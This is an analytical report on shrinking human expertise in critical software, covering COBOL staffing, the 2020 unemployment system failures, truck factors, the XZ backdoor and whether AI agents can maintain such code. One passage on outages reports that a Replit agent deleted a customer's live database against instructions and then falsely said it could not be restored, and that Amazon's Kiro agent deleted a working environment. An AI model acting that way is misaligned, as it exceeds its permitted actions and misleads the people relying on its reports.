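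Estimates of the number of COBOL programmers are no better. Cobsolete starts from a study that found two million in 2000, assumes that 5% retire and 15,000 join each year, and estimates roughly one million in 2020 and 430,000 in 2030. Hicks disagrees, noting that most members of a Facebook group for COBOL programmers are between 25 and 35 and that more people around the world are training in the language. The assumed retirement rate and the Facebook group are both too weak as evidence to settle the question.

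### Old federal systems and the people who run them

Audits of particular systems give firmer evidence. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 US federal agencies to each name the three old systems they most needed to replace. The auditors scored the 69 systems named and examined the worst 11, which were 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Five of them show the range of staffing problems.

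| System | Age in years | Yearly running cost | What officials said about staff and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts | 60 | $8.7 million, for one of the two agencies that use it | The average age of the team is above 60 |
| Business tax records | 59 | $331.8 million | Fewer skilled people are available for a system in assembly language |
| Indian Health Service patient records | 55 | $71 million, for central software work and licences | The agency that wrote it is moving to another system, and its expertise is dwindling |
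| Agriculture Department payroll | 41 | $103.8 million | In 2024 the department had too few staff to write a replacement plan |
| Energy Department personnel data | 25 | $4.4 million, including two linked applications | COBOL programmers are extremely difficult to recruit |

Eight of the 11 systems use old languages such as COBOL and assembly language. GAO's scoring partly explains this share, because it gave systems points for using such languages. About 30 of all 69 systems use them, and even those 69 are the ones agencies were most worried about. GAO notes that nobody knows how much old technology the government has in total.

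Old programs often run on new machines. The oldest hardware under the two tax systems in the worst 11 was a year old or less, so the government can replace the equipment that runs a 1960s program more easily than it can find people to change the program. Defense and Energy officials both said they had the skills they needed for now. Their shortage is therefore a forecast, but it is fairly likely to come true because one team's average age is above 60. GAO does describe one serious failure, in July 2020, of a system that operates dams and power plants remotely. But that system also had obsolete hardware and unsupported software, and GAO does not attribute the failure to a lack of knowledge.

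Agencies have been slow to replace these systems. By February 2025, they had replaced only three of the ten that GAO considered most urgent in 2019. The Defense Department announced in 2000 that it would retire its contract system in 2002, but in 2025 was still looking for money to modernise the system. The department has begun testing tools that translate the code automatically. The Indian Health Service expects to spend $4.0 billion to $5.9 billion on its new records system and to finish in 2035, so it will need people to maintain the old one until then. Young programmers have little reason to spend years learning a system their employer plans to switch off, which may be one reason the teams keep ageing.

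### The unemployment systems of 2020

In spring 2020, many people came to believe there was a COBOL crisis. As businesses closed in the pandemic, US unemployment claims rose about tenfold within three weeks. Websites crashed and claimants waited for months. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed on television for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state's benefit system was more than 40 years old.

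The shortage of programmers does not explain the crashes. According to Hicks, the website where people filed claims in New Jersey, written in the newer language Java, failed while the COBOL programs behind it kept working. Bill Hinshaw, who runs a network of veteran programmers called the COBOL Cowboys, also told Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it. Hinshaw sells COBOL expertise and likes to defend the language, but he would also have profited from a shortage. About a year later, though, he said in Beach Radio's *Anger and incredulity at hearing on NJ's unemployment system* that the mainframe side needed about $25 million of repairs.

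New Jersey also found help quickly. Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020) reports that 3,000 people answered the appeal within weeks and that officials then considered the state "sufficiently staffed on COBOL needs". *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), a blog post by the software contractor Ad Hoc, says the state hired no COBOL developers in the end. It may have used consultants instead, since Beach Radio reports that Hinshaw's company helped that spring.

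The officials who decide claims were the scarcer experts. New Jersey's labor commissioner, Robert Asaro-Angelo, told state senators in September 2020 that federal rules allowed only about 300 of his more than 700 claims staff to make a final decision, and that training a new one took more than six months (Munoz, 2020, *Labor commissioner*). About 40,000 people had not yet been paid. He argued that a new computer system would have made little difference, since "the most modernized systems in the country" had the same delays.

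He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a comparison of all 50 states suggests he was only partly right. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares the 28 states that still used COBOL for unemployment benefits with the 22 that had replaced it. From mid-March to the end of 2020, card spending fell 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose 2.1 points more in those states, though it had been smaller there before the pandemic.

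Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, uses COBOL as a sign that a system is outdated more broadly, including clumsy websites and manual work. Wisconsin's system, for instance, had about 8.6 million lines of code and rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, up from at most 100,000 in earlier years. Staff had to review each one, and the unit responsible grew from 16 people to 140.

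The states that kept COBOL were also more often Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about the virus, so residents might have spent less even if their governments had used newer computers. Navarrete adjusts for this with each state's 2016 vote, which probably removes only part of the difference. His estimates of the damage to the economy have also changed a lot. Faceless Bureaucrat's *COBOL and Our Government* (2021) quotes an early draft that put it at $181 billion, while the May 2026 draft puts it at at least $40 billion. The two estimates use different methods and prices, and both are too imprecise to show more than that the delays were costly.

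The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) attributes the delays to old computer systems, too few staff for the number of claims, and late, unclear guidance from Washington. States took 38 days on average to make the first payment under a new programme for the self-employed. Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021) reports that states with modern systems started the new programmes faster. But in a later audit of ten agencies, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) found only one whose modernisation plans had made claims processing faster or more accurate.

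The old systems did the most harm when governments needed to change them. Many of the people drafting the emergency law in March 2020 wanted to raise benefits to a larger share of each person's former wage. According to a congressional adviser whom Navarrete consulted, they knew that reprogramming the state systems to do this would take too long. Congress instead gave every claimant an extra $600 a week, and more than half of them received more than they had earned at work. Naur had predicted that a program whose experts have gone would cause trouble when it needed to be changed.

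It is hard to say how much of that difficulty came from a shortage of programmers, because an old, tangled program is slow to change even for an expert. But the teams were small. My TechDecisions reports that Colorado had one full-time programmer on its system before the pandemic and Rhode Island had three, and that many states' systems had no documentation. The 3,000 volunteers could not have replaced such people immediately, because they knew COBOL but not the particular state's program. Hicks thinks the states created the shortage by laying off maintenance programmers to save money.

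New Jersey has since rebuilt the part that failed, the application form. According to NASCIO's *NJ Digital Experience Agency Program Solutions* (2025), an outside consultant built the old form in 2004, and more than 460,000 people have used the new one. Larson (2026) points out in *Don't Inhale* that there is still a COBOL mainframe behind it.

### Counting the people a project cannot lose

Programmers measure this kind of dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. The name comes from a grim joke about how many of them a truck would have to hit. Under one common rule, a project is in trouble once nobody left on it knows the contents of more than half its files, counting each file that no remaining person understands.

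Take an invented project with ten files and four developers:

| Developer | Files the developer knows well |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Chen | 8, 9 |
| Dee | 10 |

If Ana leaves, nobody knows files 1 to 4. The project can go on with four of its ten files lost, and losing any other single person would do less damage. If Ben leaves as well, nobody knows files 5, 6 and 7 either. Seven files, more than half, then have no expert, so the truck factor is two. If Chen learned files 1 to 4, it would rise to three, because no two departures would then leave more than five files without an expert.

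In real projects, researchers have to estimate who understands the code. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) does this from the history of changes. Its method gives programmers credit for creating a file and for each later change they make to it, and takes some away whenever other people change it. Of 133 popular projects on GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two, meaning that losing one or two developers would put the project in serious trouble. Among the projects' developers who answered a survey, 84% at least partly agreed that the method had found the main authors, but only 53% at least partly agreed with the truck factor. Some said that others could take over, or that good documentation would help.

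Projects sometimes survive such a loss. In a 2019 study of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues found that 315 had lost all the core developers they depended on. New core developers took over 128 of these, or 41%, mostly because they used the software themselves. Popular projects have many users who might take over, so a little-known component would probably find a successor less often.

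The method also assumes that people understand the code they submit. If Ana had an agent write files 1 to 4 and submitted them under her own name, the calculation would still count her as their expert, even if she understood them no better than the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood their games. As agents write more of the code, truck factors calculated from change histories will tend to be too high.

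### How one tired maintainer let an attacker in

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in almost every Linux system. For more than a decade, one Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, several people unknown to the project's members complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Tan was publishing new versions.

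In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions of XZ that contained a back door. Tan had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like compression test samples. A script that was in the download package but not in the project's public source code extracted the harmful code when someone built the program. On several kinds of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library indirectly, so the back door would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on the machine without logging in.

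Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the back door had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and most investigators suspect a government.

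Collin's exhaustion did not make the attack certain, and a patient attacker might have fooled a larger team too. But a second long-standing maintainer could have questioned the odd files and would have made it harder to push Collin into trusting a stranger. Catching the attack depended on luck and on someone unusually skilled at tracing a small symptom through several layers of software. Reliance on automation may erode this kind of debugging skill first.

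### Who will succeed the maintainers

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system under most servers and phones, is in a much stronger position than XZ. Many companies pay people to work on it, and its truck factor is in the dozens. Its weakness is replacing the people who maintain it. In 2020 its creator, Linus Torvalds, said that new maintainers were hard to find and that the existing ones were getting old, many of them in their fifties. Torvalds is now 56. In early 2026 the developers added a written plan for replacing him. If he could no longer do the job, senior maintainers would start discussing a successor within 72 hours.

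There is little evidence on maintainers' ages elsewhere. Tidelift, which pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed about 400 of them in 2024. The share younger than 26 had fallen from 25% to 10% since 2021, while the share between 46 and 65 had doubled. Different people may have answered each time, and young maintainers may have lost interest in the survey. About 60% said they were unpaid.

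Most of this shortage predates AI code generation. The programmers on the Defense Department's team learned their trade decades before coding agents existed. Many colleges stopped teaching COBOL in the 1980s, according to a security expert in Communications of the ACM, and students preferred newer languages with better prospects. State governments cut maintenance staff, and companies used XZ for years without paying Collin. The programmers often left no documentation. Polizeros, who converted old programs for a living, had never seen a programmer's guide to any of them.

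These causes affected particular languages and projects while the total number of programmers kept growing. An employer who could not find a COBOL programmer could therefore retrain someone who knew Java, which Derek Britton of the COBOL company Micro Focus calls relatively straightforward. Retraining would work less well if reliance on AI had weakened programming skill in general.

### What AI changed for maintainers in 2026

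So far AI has mainly affected maintainers by giving them more to read. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reports of security faults, largely because people were submitting reports that AI had made up. The share of reports that described a real fault had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, and a small team of volunteers had to check every report.

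A few months later, there were many more reports and they were much better. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer, wrote that the kernel's security team had received two or three reports a week two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Stenberg described a similar change at curl, where he was spending hours a day on good reports.

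Finding real faults makes software safer if someone repairs them before attackers use them. Each repair needs a person who understands the surrounding code well enough to judge whether the change is safe. An AI can draft both the report and the repair, but the kernel's rules still require a person to sign every contribution and take responsibility for it. In projects with one or two maintainers, all that work falls on them.

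AI may also make it harder to choose successors. Open-source projects have usually recruited maintainers by watching who sends good changes over months or years. When an agent can write a good small change for anyone, a maintainer learns much less from such a change about the person who sent it. The XZ backdoor gave maintainers another reason to be careful about whom they trust.

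## Whether AI can replace the missing human understanding

Sceptics can accept that fewer people understand critical software and still expect it to be safe, because they think AI will supply the missing understanding.

### The compiler comparison

The best argument that AI can replace human understanding is that compilers did something similar. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine. Compilers took over that work, and today few professional programmers can write machine code. Hardly any could follow the machine code of the programs they maintain, yet banks and power grids run on such code. Compilers also became better than most people at making programs fast, and programmers used the time they saved to build larger ones. If an AI model turns English into code the way a compiler turns code into machine instructions, losing the ability to read code should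 do no more harm than losing the ability to read assembly language did.

Compilers make mistakes, too. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by testing them on randomly generated programs. Some of the bugs made a compiler silently produce the wrong instructions. Ordinary programmers had rarely run into these bugs, so a tool does not have to be perfect before people can safely stop checking its output.

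The usual reply is that a compiler follows a fixed specification and an AI model does not. When a C programmer divides 7 by 2 using whole numbers, the language standard fixes the answer at 3, so anyone who reads that line knows the result without looking at the machine code. A request such as "charge interest on overdrafts every month" leaves far more open, including whether interest starts on the day the account goes overdrawn or the day after, and whether the bank rounds fractions of a penny or drops them. The model has to settle these points, and its choices appear only in the code, so the person who made the request may never learn what they were.

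AI models differ from compilers in being random, but that matters less than what developers keep. A developer can set a model to give the same code for the same request every time, and it would still fill in details the request left open without flagging them. Developers keep their source code and compile it again after every change, whereas with an agent they usually keep the generated code and lose the conversation that produced it. The next change starts from that code, so someone or something has to understand it.

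Sceptics can answer that bank managers have always asked for software in vague English and never read the code. They relied on programmers to fill the gaps sensibly and to ask when a gap mattered, and an agent could do the same. This is a good answer, but it compares agents to programmers instead of compilers, so it depends on whether agents are good enough at a programmer's job. Compilers have also been harmless partly because chip makers and compiler teams still employ people who can trace a wrong instruction back to the rule that produced it. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a line of code written by a language model.

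Tests can partly make up for missing human understanding. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. But a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Someone also has to supply the right answers. If an agent misreads a request and then writes both the code and the tests, the code can pass even though it does the wrong thing.

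### What agents can maintain

METR rates an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

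The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short, which would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Still, the horizons have grown faster than careful forecasts predicted. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged that forecast much too cautious.

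A payment system needs a success rate far above 50%, unless an automatic check can separate the successes from the failures. Such checks also help explain why the models have improved so quickly at programming. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer and developers can train a model by rewarding correct results. It warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

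Results from companies' own work are more modest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its internal agents, which finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models for users. That software has to be fast and correct on specialised hardware, so it is closer to foundational software than most benchmark tasks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real tasks, usually including the maintenance of old systems, seldom come with a clear statement of what counts as success.

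Two benchmarks test maintenance directly. One is *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents had to bring an old version of a project up to a later one over as many as 20 rounds of changes. The 100 tasks came from 68 real Python projects, and each covered an average of 233 days of the project's history. One agent studied the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another wrote the code. Most of the 20 models tested got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, meaning a change that breaks something that used to work, and only two did so in more than half. The newest models had improved the most, and the paper is from March 2026, so the best current models would probably do better.

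Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful code with the human developers' code. Fifteen of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as naming and line length, better than people did. All 20 scored worse than people on a maintainability index that penalises tangled logic. That index is only a formula, though, and tangled code may matter less if AI also maintains it.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. The task, agent and tests were the same both times, so any difference came from the starting code.

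| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Later tasks solved when starting from the agent's own code | 5.6 percentage points fewer |
| Later tasks solved with all earlier tests still passing | 14.0 points fewer |
| Agent-written starting points that already failed an earlier test | About two thirds |
| Later tasks on those failing starting points that ended with every test passing | 1.9% |
| Later tasks solved when the agent's own code passed every earlier test | 2.7 points more, which could be chance |

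An agent's earlier work, when correct, was no harder for an agent to build on than human work. Nearly all the harm came from mistakes that stayed in the code. This supports the sceptics because it suggests agents can maintain code no person has read, as long as something catches each mistake before the next change. The agents in the study never saw the tests that exposed their mistakes, but a real project can keep its tests and run them after every change.

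The projects were small, though. A typical one had about 1,700 lines, and a typical change altered 17 lines in one file. The older unemployment and payroll systems have millions of lines. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the gains from AI are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature systems. They note that no study they reviewed had set out to test this.

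Bigger projects have shown a similar weakness. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. The agents could check their work against an established compiler, but towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke working parts. The models have improved a lot since then.

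### Translating COBOL and finding old faults

Translating COBOL into a newer language suits AI better than most maintenance does, because engineers can use the old program's output as the correct answer. They run both versions on the same transactions and compare every output. They can also replay years of past records to test dates such as leap days and year-ends.

Small differences matter when translating COBOL to Java. Suppose an account holds £1,237.00 and earns 1.5% a year, paid monthly. One month's interest is £1.54625. Unless the programmer asks for rounding, COBOL drops the extra digits and pays £1.54, while a Java version that rounds to the nearest penny pays £1.55. Across a million accounts, the difference would average about half a penny each, or £5,000 a month. Comparing the two programs' outputs would expose this on the first night, but it would not test a rule for a type of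 account that appears in no recorded transaction.

Most public claims about AI translation of COBOL come from companies that sell it. Morgan Stanley, which built a tool for its own use, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of old code and saved developers 280,000 hours. It mostly wrote plain-English descriptions of the old programs, which developers then used to write new ones. This has an advantage over line-by-line translation, which produces what programmers call "JOBOL", Java that is as hard to understand as the original COBOL.

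AI is strongest at finding faults. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a two-year contest in August 2025 in which automated systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code for flaws that the organisers had planted. Without human help, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and repaired 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a fault in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Security specialists had reviewed that code many times, so the fault did not stay hidden for lack of human experts.

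These results weaken the worry considerably. An AI that can find a mistake generations of experts missed does not need those experts to tell it how the code works. But a security fault is a relatively clear target, since nobody wants a stranger to take over the machine, whereas an odd rule in a payroll program may be a mistake or may reflect a union agreement from 1983.

### Proof in place of reading

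Machine-checked proof is one way to trust code that nobody has read. An engineer first writes a specification, which states in a formal logical language what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A program called a proof checker tests each step against a short list of logical rules and rejects any proof with a false step, whoever wrote it. People therefore need to trust only the specification, the assumptions about the machine, and the checker, which can be a few thousand lines long.

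The Utah researchers' compiler tests show how well formal proof can work. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. In about six years of computer time, they found no wrong-code bugs in the proved stages, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. They did find mistakes in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover.

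Few programs have been proved correct because the work takes so long. In 2009, Australian researchers proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, which took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write long proofs, which removes much of the labor. If a model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

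What people still have to understand is the specification. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its transfer program is correct:

1. The first specification is that the total money in all accounts stays the same. A program that does nothing meets it, and so does one that sends every payment to the wrong customer.
2. The bank adds that the payer's balance falls by the amount, the payee's rises by the same amount and no other account changes. The proof now rules out both of those programs, but not one that pays twice when the network delivers the same message twice.
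3. The bank adds that the program acts on each message number only once. This works unless some shop's terminal gives every message the same number, in which case customers get their second coffee free.

A proof checker could not have found what was missing at any of these steps, because each program met its specification. The bank needed someone who knew how payments go wrong. That person does not have to read the program, and a page of specification is much easier to read than ten thousand lines of code, so proof could greatly reduce the amount of human understanding a critical system needs. An AI could also suggest the missing conditions, and probably would for something as common as transfers, but it is less likely to know about the shop's terminals.

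Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a group of attacks that read secret data by measuring small differences in a processor's timing. Earlier proofs of secrecy were still logically sound, but they assumed a processor without that weakness.

Most legacy systems have no specification. An AI could instead use the old program as the specification and prove that a new one behaves exactly like it. A bank could then replace its COBOL safely, but it would keep every old mistake without knowing which of its rules were mistakes.

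### When the AI service is missing

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services failed for more than four hours after its engineers installed a monitoring program that overloaded the system controlling their servers. They found the cause quickly but needed the overloaded system to remove the program, so they had to work around it. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude for hours while many other sites were also failing. The second case is more worrying for critical software because people lost access to the AI at the same time as the services they might have used it to repair.

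AI-made changes can themselves cause outages. In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a working environment, which interrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to an engineer's overly broad access permissions and said that it affected one service in part of China. Both companies recovered, and human engineers have also deleted many databases. Still, these cases show that owners may need to recover from an agent's mistake when they are least willing to trust the agent again.

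Suppliers can also withhold a model. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the order a month later. An agency that had relied on Claude to maintain an old benefits system would have needed a replacement in the meantime. Anthropic has also kept its Mythos models from the general public. According to Michels and colleagues, it first offered Mythos to 11 partners and about 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, because the model was so good at exploiting faults. A volunteer maintainer outside that group had to work without it. High demand can also limit access. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi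 K3 because it had too few computers to serve everyone.

Michels and colleagues found that nearly all serious coding tools let users switch between models from different suppliers, so losing one supplier need not stop the work. Many of these tools can also run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. A bank can keep a copy of such a model on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off.

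The weakness of this fallback is that the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI gives an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at 4.4 months.

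The gap between open and closed models may be wider on questions that the models' developers could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. If the best closed models handle 27-hour tasks and that length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model three months behind would handle tasks of roughly 15 hours, one six months behind 9 hours, and one nine months behind 5 hours. Mozilla considers either kind of model adequate for tasks of under eight hours.

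Most repairs in an emergency are shorter than that, so an open-weight model is a good fallback for a bank or power company that prepares it in advance. Preparation is the difficult part. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, which takes a large server with several specialised processors. The organisation also has to give the model access to its code and logs, and test it on a set of practice repairs. An organisation that tried to arrange this during a widespread outage would compete with others for the same rented computers.

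### Shared errors and questions without a test

When many companies use the same model, they may get the same mistake. Programs written separately by people can also share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program, then ran each on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated, because the students found the same parts difficult.

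AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. This makes it less useful to have one model review another's code. If an agent makes 100 mistakes, a reviewer that misses one in ten would leave 10 in the code, while a reviewer that tends to miss the same mistakes the agent makes, and so misses six in ten, would leave 60.

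People learn to program differently from AI models, so they are likely to have different blind spots. That is a reason to keep some human programmers even if they make more mistakes than the AI. But they can check its code only if they can still read code well, and if most of them learned by working with the same few models, they may develop similar blind spots.

Models are still weaker than people at decisions that have no test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects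 of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days, while people decide what to pursue, direct the work and judge the results.

None of these tasks involves a bank or a power grid, and models are improving on them too. Even if models became better at this role, a bank would have another reason to keep people in it. Whether to refund a customer or delay a payment depends partly on what the bank owes people, and regulators will want a person to be accountable for the decision. That person needs to understand the business and the available choices, but not necessarily the code.

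### A failed wage payment, with and without AI

A hypothetical bank receives all its customers' wages in one file each night. A COBOL program from the 1980s reads the file, adds each payment to the right account and counts the payments. After every 100,000 payments, it checks that the count has gone up, then saves its progress. The programmer gave the counter six digits, so it cannot go above 999,999.

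On the last working night of November, the file holds 1.2 million payments for the first time. At the millionth payment, the counter resets to zero. That is less than the last saved count of 900,000, so the check fails and the program stops at 2 a.m. One million people have received their wages, 100,000 more than the saved count shows, and 200,000 are still waiting. Rents and mortgage payments will start to leave customers' accounts, including theirs, at 6 a.m.

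Restarting the program from its saved note would be the dangerous mistake, because the program would then pay 100,000 people a second time. At £2,000 each, the bank would pay out an extra £200 million. Santander's British bank made a similar mistake on Christmas Day 2021, when it sent 75,000 payments twice, worth £130 million.

| Step | An engineer who knows the system, without AI | An AI agent, with nobody who knows the system |
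|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Sees the count fall to zero in the log and suspects the counter | Reads the program and the log together and finds the counter within minutes |
| Work out who has been paid | Remembers that the program changes accounts before it saves its note, and checks the accounts | Finds the same thing if it reads that part of the code or checks the accounts, but the note alone would mislead it |
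| Choose a repair | Puts the last 200,000 payments in a second file with its own total | Probably suggests the same, or else a seven-digit counter, which could upset other programs that read the saved note |
| Test the repair | Tries a few hundred payments on a copy of the system | Runs the whole file on a copy and compares every account |
| Decide about the 6 a.m. payments | Gives managers an estimate of when the wages will arrive | Gives managers an estimate that nobody in the room can check |

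A current agent would probably do well at this, because it can find the cause in the code, read what happened in the log, and test the repair on a copy of the accounts. It would also be faster than the engineer at nearly every step. The best arrangement is for the agent to work with the engineer, who needs to ask only how the agent knows that 900,000 is the right number.

Without the engineer, the outcome depends on whether the agent checks the accounts and whether the bank has a copy of the system to test on. If the agent relies on the saved note and the bank has no test copy, someone has to approve the restart at 4 a.m. with only the agent's explanation to judge it by, and that explanation will be clear and confident whether or not it is correct.

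If the AI service is down as well, the bank has to bring in programmers who have never seen the system. Someone who reads COBOL could find the counter within a few hours, but might not find it by 6 a.m., and would be more likely than the engineer to believe the saved note. Bainbridge's argument that people must take over exactly when the work is hardest applies to them. A bank can take a long time to recover from a failed night's processing. In June 2012, an upgrade to the Royal Bank of Scotland group's overnight scheduling software failed. More than 6.5 million customers had trouble with their accounts, some for weeks, and regulators fined the group £56 million.

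## Ways of keeping the skill, and how well they have worked

If critical software still needs people who understand it, someone has to spend time or money to maintain that understanding. Toolmakers, teachers, employers, regulators and governments could each contribute. Researchers have tested several tools and lessons on students, mostly over hours or weeks, but most ideas for working programmers are still proposals.

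### Tools that leave learners some of the thinking

One way to protect learning is to make people explain AI-written code before they can use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, had 78 novices spend up to 90 minutes building a web page for choosing university courses. A third worked by hand, a third used AI freely, and the rest used AI through a plug-in that blocked each change until they had explained in their own words how the code worked. Another AI model marked the explanations and replied to shallow ones with guiding questions.

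Sankaranarayanan then switched off everyone's AI and introduced a bug. The page no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a chosen course appeared on screen but vanished when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| Measure | By hand | Free use of AI | AI, explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
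| Average score of the finished page | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Requiring people to explain their code added about 16 minutes and seems to have prevented most of the harm. With groups this small, the true gap between the two AI groups could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The plug-in may also have prepared people for the test, because it asked how the code handled "state updates", where the planted fault was. People repaired the code right after building it, so the benefit might not last. Most people who had to explain their code found it annoying at first, and many would probably turn such a feature off if they could.

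The six people who succeeded after using AI freely had asked it an average of 4.2 questions about the code, compared with 0.4 among the others. This resembles the six patterns of use in the Trio experiment. An earlier study, *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar and Huang, 2024), compared several ways of making learners think about generated code. The best was a dialogue in which the learner says what each step should do before seeing the code for it.

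Withholding the answer may not be enough. In October 2026, a team at Tsinghua University published two randomised trials of its own teaching system in *AI Cosmos*. The system places a learner in a scenario with several AI characters, such as an explainer and a mentor. For programming, it adds a workspace where the learner writes, runs and debugs code. The trials compared it with an ordinary chatbot and with a chatbot told to act as a teacher, all running on the same model. The larger trial covered law and the smaller one covered programming.

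| Group | Law: students | Law: gain in points at once | Law: gain after four weeks | Programming: students | Programming: score after one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 37 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 17 | 61.5 |
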